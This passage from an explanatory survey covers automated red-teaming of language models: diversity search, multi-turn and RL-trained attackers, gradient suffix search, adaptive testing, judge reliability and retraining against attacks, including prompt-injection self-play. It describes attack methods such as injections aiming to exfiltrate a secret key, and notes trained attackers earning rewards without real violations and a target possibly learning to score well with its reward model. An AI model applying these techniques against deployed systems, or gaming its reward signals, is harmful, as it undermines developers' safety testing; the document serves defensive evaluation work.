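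The method can put attacks in the wrong cell. *FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) reran it on Llama 2-chat 7B with a much smaller rewriting model. GPT-4 classified 92% of the attacks as successful, as in the original study, but Llama Guard 2 classified only 49% as successful because it also required the reply to match the cell's risk category. Many attacks worked but belonged in other cells, so the grid looked more diverse than it was.

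FERRET writes several candidates per round, discards those in the wrong category and uses a trained scoring model to pick the best. Its attack success rate reached 95% on both measures. The paper presents this as a 46-point gain over Rainbow Teaming, but adding only the category filter to Rainbow Teaming raised its success rate, as measured by Llama Guard 2, from 49% to 89%. FERRET was faster than this filtered version, reaching 75% in 112 minutes instead of 202, and 90% in 299 minutes instead of 352.

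FERRET picks a cell to work on with probability proportional to exp((1 − z)/T), where z is the success score of the cell's current attack and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks a cell with a score of 0.1 about five times as often as a cell with a score of 0.9 (e^1.6 ≈ 5.0). A lower temperature makes it favor low-scoring cells more strongly.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every attack that scores above 0.6, whereas Rainbow Teaming keeps only one per cell. Against Ministral 8B, it kept an average of 10,418 attacks, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Its headline success rate of 95.55% covers only the best attack in each cell on one dataset. It was faster than Rainbow Teaming on two of four targets and slower on the other two.

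The two teams disagree about how to score attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer pairwise comparisons because they match human judgments better, and because a fixed scale can't identify better attacks once a search has reached the top score. Dang and colleagues object that comparisons require too much computation when a cell holds many attacks. A developer who wants a hundred strong test cases may prefer comparisons, while one who needs thousands of training examples will probably have to use scores. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from diverse prompts to diverse attacker models.

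### Taxonomies and longer conversations

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces HARM, which divides risks much more finely and then continues the attack over several turns. HARM splits eight broad risks into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors, mostly with GPT-4's help. It combines these with six ways of asking, including a direct question, role play and a false premise. GPT-3.5 Turbo then writes about 128,000 opening questions, while the program adjusts its sampling to spread them evenly over the taxonomy. The same questions can test any number of models, so they need to be written only once.

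Testing across several categories exposed weaknesses that a narrower test would have missed. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a safety score of 96 out of 100 for crime but only 78 for medical, legal and financial guidance.

For the later turns, the researchers trained an attacker model on the human attackers' side of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworker conversations, whereas chatbots are normally trained on the assistant's side. To adapt the attacker to a particular target, they sampled several possible messages at each turn, kept the one that drew the least safe reply, and trained the attacker on the messages they kept. This may teach it to neglect messages that look harmless but set up a later success.

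Before this second stage, the attacker held five-turn conversations with six models. Average safety fell at every turn for four of them, while for Mistral and Zephyr it fell and then recovered. The team also reported a flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score r drops by at least τ from one turn to the next:

rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁ ≥ τ for some turn i

This measure misses slow declines. With τ at 5, a conversation with scores of 4, 3 and −3 counts as a flip. One with scores of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 does not, although it ends lower.

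### Trained attackers and mode collapse

Developers can also train the attacker's weights by reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as rewards. The trained model can write new attacks with little compute, but training it may take many thousands of replies from the target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues avoided standard reinforcement learning for this reason, since each trial would have been a whole conversation.

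Training of this kind is especially prone to mode collapse, in which the attacker comes to rely on only a few tricks. Suppose an attacker starts out using two tricks equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. If each round of training multiplies a trick's share of the attacks by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 1, the better trick makes up 98% of the attacks after ten rounds (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1). The developer then rarely sees the other trick, even though it still works 40% of the time.

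Developers can encourage varied attacks by adding a novelty term, λD(X), to the attacker's reward. HARM's opening questions also make the attacker start in many different places. Some developers, such as OpenAI with GPT-Red, train the attacker and its target together, so an attack is no longer rewarded once the target resists it.

Training only part of the attack generator may also help. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a Capital One system that learns only which harmful requests and jailbreak tactics to combine. It has about 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics to choose from, and pairing one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations. A network with about 2,200 parameters predicts which combinations will work, and one setting controls the balance between exploring widely and concentrating on past successes. In runs of 10,000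 trials, the system more than doubled the success rate of random combination on three open-weight models and found a wider range of successful requests. Each run took 70 to 120 GPU hours, or about 25 to 43 GPU seconds per trial.

### Gradient search

Someone who has the target model's weights can use gradient search, which starts with a forbidden request and some added text and calculates which changes to that text would make a compliant reply more likely. It repeats this until the target complies or the search reaches a set limit. The output is a string to attach to a request. The main resource needed is computation, since the program has to trace the effect of each input token back through the whole model. The strings often look like random characters, so a simple filter may catch them, and they show little about how ordinary users would phrase an attack.

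This method can still fall within C even though bank customers have no access to the tuned weights, because the bank started from a public model that an attacker can download and run the search on. Derczynski and colleagues describe the two gradient-related methods in garak as highly transferable between models. The bank's engineers should therefore test strings found on the original model as well as those found on their own checkpoint.

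### CART: letting each result choose the next test

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed library and uses earlier results to choose what to test next, without training any model. A run has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the program chooses one of 12 risk categories and a testing strategy, and it may fetch a related case, called a seed, from an existing benchmark. The attacker, target and judge then carry out one test. Each round takes about three model calls, and the rounds must run in order because each depends on the one before.

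The first rounds mostly try each category once. Later, the program usually picks a category by Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide a budget between known weaknesses and uncertain ones. If a category has had n tests and f failures, the program draws a random number:

θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

The method draws a plausible failure rate for each attack category from a Beta distribution based on the results so far, then tests the category with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when a category has few results. Suppose the model has failed 4 of 10 fraud tests and passed the only privacy test. Fraud has the higher expected failure rate, but privacy still gets the higher draw about 36% of the time because its distribution is so wide. A category with one failure in 50 tests would almost never get the highest draw.

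A separate rule prevents repeated wording. The attacker model receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and is instructed to change at least three features, such as the language, the document format or the role of the person asking. It records what it changed so that a reviewer can check. An old pattern can return once its description drops off the list.

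The rule varies the wording within a category, but a run can still concentrate on a few categories. In one 99-round run, the first failure came in round 13, and two categories received 58 of the 87 tests after the initial scan. This concentration helps explore a weakness but leaves fewer tests for the other categories.

The researchers compared CART with replaying the seeds unchanged, using seven targets and three families of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was the attacker and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the judge. According to the paper's summary, CART had a higher failure rate and average risk on every target with replay results, but the paper's discussion of the first family describes this as only "usually" true.

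- **Frontier** has 76 cases drawn mostly from security frameworks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini and GLM-5.2 were especially sensitive to adaptive tests, and Claude had the lowest measured risk. The gaps were largest where replay had found almost nothing.
- **JAH** has 760 cases from three benchmarks of harmful requests and tasks. DeepSeek and Gemini were the most exposed. GLM's failure rate rose by 15.07 percentage points over replay, and Claude's also rose substantially. Grok 4.3 rose less because replay had already exposed much of its weakness. GPT-5.5 started from the lowest replay rate, and Kimi K2.6 had a higher average risk than its failure rate would suggest.
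- **Agentic** has 3,254 cases that involve tools. Replay found almost no failures, while CART found substantial rates for every target. Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.5 ranked as more exposed than they had on text, and Claude had the lowest failure rate.

The JAH results are less one-sided when broken down by capability. The table gives average risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for the three capabilities that both methods tested on all seven targets, with CART's score first and replay's second.

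| Target | Domain judgment | Instruction following | Tool governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.07 / 0.53 | 2.85 / 1.41 | 1.19 / 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.06 / 0.17 | 1.60 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 1.22 / 0.39 | 1.15 / 1.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 0.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
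| GPT-5.5 | 1.01 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.08 |

CART scores higher in 13 of the 21 comparisons and lower in eight. A team that replaced its fixed tests with CART could therefore miss some weaknesses that the fixed tests would catch.

The two methods also test for partly different things. The failures CART finds include false claims, overconfidence and unnecessary refusals, and on JAH these were more common than successful jailbreaks, so some of its advantage over replay must come from testing for more kinds of failure. The comparison also does not show how much the feedback contributes, because the study had no version that rewrote the seeds without learning from results. The Capital One experiment is better evidence of the feedback's contribution, since its baseline combined the same ingredients at random.

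The failure rate depended heavily on the choice of attacker model. In a separate experiment on the Frontier cases with Kimi as the target, each of the seven models was used as attacker and as judge. With Claude attacking and Gemini judging, as in the main study, CART found failures in 9.7% of tests, against 4.1% for replay. With GPT-5.5 attacking and the same judge, CART's rate was 77.0%. The attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation between pairings and the judge for 5.6%. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak, so the bank's red team should try more than one attacker model.

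### Measuring diversity and coverage

A common diversity score is based on Self-BLEU, which measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with the others. Dang and colleagues use 1 − Self-BLEU, so a higher score means more varied wording. RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming both scored about 0.84. Because the calculation is slow for large sets, the team applied it to only one attack per cell, so the score does not show whether the full set of 10,418 attacks was equally varied. Word overlap can also mislead, because two paraphrases of one trick may share few words.

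Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, partly solve that problem. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark for agent security, reports similarities of 0.02 to 0.14 between its attacks and those in existing benchmarks. This comparison measures novelty but not variety within the set, so a set that repeated one new attack many times could score just as well.

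Coverage is the share of a chosen taxonomy that the tests reached. CART's 12 risk categories and nine capabilities form 108 cells, so 1,000 tests spread evenly would give each cell about nine. If the model resisted all nine attacks in a cell, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, assuming independent tests. A team should record the number of attempts in each cell as well as the number of successful attacks, because otherwise an untested cell looks the same as one where the model resisted every attack. Even tests that cover every cell don't cover risks that the taxonomy leaves out. The bank would have to add its own, such as unauthorised transfers and promises of credit.

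Results for each scenario matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates the benchmark treats as equivalent. But in one of the 21 scenarios, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The confidence intervals were wide (36–80% and 1–30%) but did not overlap.

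## How a successful attack is recognised and counted

The bank's engineers use the judge's labels to decide which attacks need a fix, which to train on, and whether a new checkpoint looks safer than the last. False alarms waste some of that work, while successful attacks that the judge misses leave weaknesses in place and lower the reported success rate.

### Exact checks

A short program can detect some successful attacks. The bank's red team can plant an invented account number in the assistant's private data and search each reply for it, or log every tool call and look for a transfer the customer never requested. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, uses programmatic checks wherever possible. Each case has true-or-false checks on the agent's tool calls and sent emails, combined with AND and OR into one formula for the user's task and another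 for the attack. The formulas are separate because an agent can complete the user's task and carry out the attacker's instruction in the same run. If the outcome is free text, a program extracts the relevant field, and a model answers one yes/no question about that field alone.

An exact check returns the same result every time, but it misses anything its author did not anticipate. A search for the planted number fails if the assistant writes the digits as words, and a check on transfers does not detect a false promise of a loan. In this benchmark, a check that crashes counts as false, so it looks the same as a resisted attack.

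Exact matching works much worse as a test of meaning. One common rule counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, although such a reply may contain nothing harmful. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found that 82% of the evaluators built into garak are rule-based. They scored the same replies with garak's default evaluators and with a language model, and the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Replacing evaluators raised accuracy, measured as agreement with another model, GPT-5.2, from 72% to 89%.

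### Rubrics and classifiers

Deciding whether a reply really helps someone commit fraud requires a judge that understands the text. A red team may use a classifier trained on labelled replies or give a general model a written rubric. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a rubric from the company Scale AI with two scores. Graders score the user's request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the same request look more malicious. They then score how much the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

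Dividing the judgment into parts also seems to help models. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods, five of which used the same underlying model, on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. On the first set, it was 92.3% accurate and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single verdict, was among the weakest. On the second set, JADES was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. The creators of JADES also built the first set, but JADES led on the second set too, which a rival method's creators built.

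Accuracy also depends on which model judges the replies. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 16.5% of its flags were wrong. Three small general-purpose models, whose prompts Gao did not tune, caught 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8%.

A judge can agree with a reference judge on most replies and still miss the successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 replies, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label and labelled most of the compliant replies as evasive. It still agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time because most of the replies were plain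 refusals. A team can catch this problem without human labels by counting how often its judge uses each label. If the judge labels 180 replies as evasions and none as compliance, for example, someone should read the evasions.

### Different definitions of success

Judges also differ because they measure different things. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

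To measure how much this matters, the team ran a gradient attack on two Llama models with 520 harmful requests each and applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies. The first author labelled every reply by a written rule that depended on severity. For hacking or weapons, a reply counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. By this rule, 48 attacks succeeded.

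| Evaluator | Llama 2 rate (%) | Llama 3 rate (%) | Missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6 | 4.6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 12 |
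| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 |

Llama 2 looks more vulnerable than Llama 3 when the HarmBench classifier counts the successful attacks, but less vulnerable when OpenAI Moderation does. Human labels show little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 harmful Llama 3 replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation reads only the reply, and most of the Llama 3 replies it wrongly flagged were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons.

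A judge can get the overall rate right and still mislabel individual replies. The GPT-4o judge with a 1–5 scale flagged 48 replies, the same number as the human, but 16 of its flags were wrong. If a developer trained a classifier on those flags, a third of them would be mislabelled. That judge's rate also depends on the cutoff. It is 4.6% when scores of 3 and above count, but 1.3% when only the top score counts, as in Qi and colleagues' work.

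These results rest on one annotator and one judge model. The evaluators agreed more on large differences between attacks than on small ones. All eight ranked a second attack, which disables the model's internal refusal signal, far above the first. All eight also rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. A team short of reviewers could start with the replies on which its judges disagree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar problem in tuned models, where measures of refusal and harmfulness did not match.

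### Judge panels

A panel combines several judges so that one model's errors do not decide the result. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used a panel when testing Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five models from different companies then reviewed each one: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An attack counted only if at least four of the five rated the reply as harmful.

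The panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 flagged attacks, so re-judging cut the count by 53%. The confirmation rate varied too much between campaigns for the same percentage reduction to correct every count. It was only 15.5% in the PAIR campaign against Opus 4.8, which accounted for about half of all rejections, and 93.8% in the TAP campaign against Fable 5.1, though that campaign used a different first scorer.

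The voting rule also affects how many attacks count as successful. Gemini confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged attacks, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. The table gives the percentage success rates for the two attack types that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Model | 1 vote required | 3 votes required | 4 votes required | 5 votes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
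| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 8.68 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 9.35 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough to count an attack as successful, but a lower rate if the rule requires three or more. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised its rate.

A second-stage panel can remove false alarms but cannot recover attacks that the first scorer missed. Its members may also make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found some behaviours on which the judges almost all agreed and were usually wrong. On a balanced sample, the judges did little better than chance. The sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it left out the easy refusals that raise accuracy elsewhere.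 Franco's panel judged similarly filtered replies, but its judges were much newer models.

### Human review

Human reviewers can recognise harms that no rule or rubric anticipated, and their labels are the standard for testing the other judges. But reviewers are too slow to read every reply, and they sometimes disagree. Two of Bin Safi's annotators gave the same label to 85.0% of one shared sample and 78.9% of another. On the first set of replies, the compliance rate was 27.1% by human labels and 16.5% by the reference judge on the same items.

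Human reviewers make some errors similar to those of models. In Gao's study, a reply that opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content misled an annotator twice. Franco found the same pattern in about a fifth of a sample of confirmed attacks on Fable 5.1, and warns that reviewers must read the whole reply. Reviewers also need to know the subject. The bank's compliance officer can recognise an unauthorised promise of credit but may need a security engineer to judge whether code would work.

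### Rewards without a violation

Judge errors do more damage when developers train an attacker on the judge's scores, because training makes whatever earned a reward more common. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where they train an attacker against guardrails for financial services. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rates how well each reply complied with policy, from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus that score. A score below 0.25 counts as a break.

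The attacker can earn a reward without breaking the intended policy. In one task, it has to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. If it leaves the data out or changes a digit of a phone number, the detector may be right to pass the text, but a scorer that doesn't check for these changes would reward the attacker for evading it. A judge can also reward an attack that achieves the wrong goal. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, but the reply reveals someone's contact details. The leak is a real failure, but it doesn't break the policy being tested.

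The team checked early runs by hand and found that the rewards could overstate the number of confirmed bypasses. The attacker now gets no reward for evasion if the required data is missing. The system also gives no reward for empty replies or unreadable scores, and excludes them from training. OpenAI also has validity checks for GPT-Red.

To study wrong-goal errors, the team searched Claude Opus 4.8's past judgments for attacks it had counted as breaks even though its written explanation suggested a different failure. One author reviewed 274 such cases and found that the attack had not achieved its goal in any of them. TypeSafe Jev, a model built for narrow decisions, rejected 223 of the 274 (81.4%).

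This shows that Opus can reward false wins, but not how often it does, because the team had selected suspicious cases. It also does not show that Jev is the better judge, because the set contained no real breaks and a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On the general log, Jev flagged only 66.5% of the breaks that Opus had recorded, and without independent labels nobody can tell which model was right about the rest.

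A smaller model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 92.3% of test cases after training on Opus's labels, up from 52.7%. That training may also have taught it Opus's mistakes. Laya's 92.3% is not directly comparable with Jev's 80.3%, because the reported precision and recall imply that Opus had recorded breaks in about 21% of Laya's cases and 58% of Jev's. The team did not train an attacker with a replacement judge, so it is unknown how using one would affect the attacks.

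### Correcting for judge errors

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the observed success rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines real successes with false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen (1978):

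true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the bank's judge flags 5% of 1,000 replies and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated true success rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. About 23 replies are therefore real successes, and the judge flagged about 21 of them. The other 29 or so flags are false alarms, so more than half of the flags are wrong, although the judge labelled about 97% of the replies correctly.

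Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction. They multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but does not add back successful attacks that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common successful attacks are. The bank's judge is about 41% precise here, but it would be 97% precise on a test set where half the replies were harmful.

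The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a labelled calibration set. If the set is small, the estimates are very uncertain. If the judge wrongly flags nine of 300 failed attacks, its false-alarm rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. Even with sensitivity fixed at 0.90, the bank's true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.8%.

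*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and that reusing a calibration on another model assumes the judge behaves the same way on both. That assumption can fail badly. In Wan and colleagues' counts, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 against Llama 3. The bank should therefore check its judge again after fine-tuning changes how the assistant writes.

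Even an observed attack success rate of zero does not put an upper limit on the true rate unless the team has independent human labels, because a judge that misses every success also produces a rate of zero (*Catching One in Five*, 2026). Reviewers need to sample unflagged replies as well as flagged ones.

### One attempt or many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1% per attempt, this chance reaches about 63% after 100 attempts. The per-attempt rate is useful for comparing attacks, while the rate within k attempts is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

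A team cannot put its average rate into this formula, because some requests are easier to break than others. If every request has a 1% chance of breaking per attempt, about 63% of requests will break within 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always breaks and the rest never do, the average rate is still 1%, but only 1% of requests will break within 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of breaking per attempt.

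*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calculates the rate from stored replies instead. If s of M replies to a request are successes, the chance that k replies drawn at random include a success is:

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from M. With two successes in ten replies, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. This figure describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ. If a model always gives the same reply to a prompt, repeating that prompt counts as one attempt.

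A team may want to know how reliable an attack is. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds on ten attempts in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt and how empty replies are scored. In Franco's TAP results, one attempt is a whole search with many prompts. An attempt that gets an empty reply counts as a failure. Across the two shared attack types, Fable 5 gave non-empty replies to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Under TAP, the success rates over all attempts were 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8, but over attempts that got a non-empty reply they were 9.7% and 10.1%.

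Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a model never misbehaves and its judge has a specificity of 0.97. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that it will wrongly count at least one of 100 replies as a success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. The bank could also have a person read the flagged replies before counting a goal as reached.

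## Training the model against the attacks

Once the bank's red team has confirmed which attacks worked, the engineers can fine-tune the assistant to resist them. One round is rarely enough, because each round changes the weights and can create weaknesses that the old attacks don't expose. Developers therefore alternate between attacking the model and retraining it, and in many systems the attacker also learns from each round.

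### Rounds of attack and retraining

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, a method they first released in 2023, gave this process a simple form. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on about 3,900 general examples and used the result as both attacker and target. They also wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand and used 1,700 of them to teach the attacker to turn one harmful prompt into a similar one. Each round then had five steps:

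1. The attacker takes prompts that worked in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The target answers each new prompt.
3. Two reward models, which are trained to imitate human ratings, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. If an answer's safety score is low, the prompt joins the attacker's training data. If both scores are high, the answer joins the target's training data.
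5. The engineers fine-tune both models on their new data and start the next round.

The helpfulness score keeps bare refusals out of the training data. One reply that declined a request scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the target did not train on it. When the team varied the cutoffs, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best, although only 272 answers passed both. Lower cutoffs let in more than twice as many answers but did not produce a better model.

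The table gives the violation rate, which is the percentage of replies that the safety reward model scored below 0.5.

| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own test set | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's test set | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

On the team's own test set, the rate fell by 84.7% according to the reward model, but human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model rated the starting model more harshly than people did, and the final model more leniently. This could happen if the target had partly learned to score well with the reward model, which was also used to select the target's training data.

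By the fourth round, the attacker succeeded only about 10% of the time, which left few failures to train on. Ge and colleagues suggest adding human red-teamers or other attack methods at that point.

MART also cannot directly correct the target on prompts it always answers harmfully, because the target trains only on its own safe answers. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by sampling five replies to each attack and pairing a safe reply with a harmful one. If the target answers a prompt safely 20% of the time, five tries will include at least one safe reply about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

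The target then learns to prefer the safe reply through direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss:

−log σ(β[log(πθ(r₀|p)/πᵢ(r₀|p)) − log(πθ(r₁|p)/πᵢ(r₁|p))])

Here p is the attack, r₀ the safe reply and r₁ the harmful one. πᵢ is the probability that the previous round's model gives a reply, πθ is that probability for the model in training, β controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes between the two, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, if training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the harmful one, the loss falls to 0.22. The attacker trains on pairs in the same way, with successful attacks as the preferred outputs.

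Diao and colleagues started both models from Llama 3 8B and ran three rounds. On a fixed test set, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. They also ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target, with these success rates in percent:

| Attacker version | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Attacker 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
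| Attacker 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

The final target looks almost secure against the original attacker but very weak against the newest one, whose attacks it had not yet trained on. A bank that reran only last month's attacks after a repair would see an attack success rate like the 3.1%, while a new attacker might achieve one closer to the 74.0%.

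### Self-play and GPT-Red

In self-play, the attacker and the defender (the target model, which is now also being trained) learn from the same contests through reinforcement learning. Each improvement in one makes the other's task harder. OpenAI moved towards this method in stages. In December 2025, its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. Google had already fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections so that it would ignore the planted instruction and continue with the user's task. Google described this work in a 2025 report on defending Gemini. OpenAI counts that report among earlier work that either used untrained attackers or trained them on narrow goals in few settings.

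GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is much larger. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Each pass through its training loop has seven steps:

1. The system picks a training environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender model.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually a tool's response, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside server.
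3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
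7. Reinforcement learning updates both models from these scores.

The trial runs in the third step help because GPT-Red can learn from each failure. OpenAI measured this with an untrained attacker. With the same number of tries, the attacker broke more of the defender's rules when it could revise a draft after seeing the result than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened with more tries.

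The limits on editing keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, such as a search result or a downloaded market report. It cannot change the search tool or the user's file of standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. The system may also require the attack to keep the tool's usual format or stay under a length limit.

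The rewards depend on the kind of attack. For an injection in a document or web page, the attacker earns a reward only if it reaches its goal within the rules. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and still complete the user's task, so it cannot win by refusing everything. For direct injections, where the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, short programs check the result, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply.

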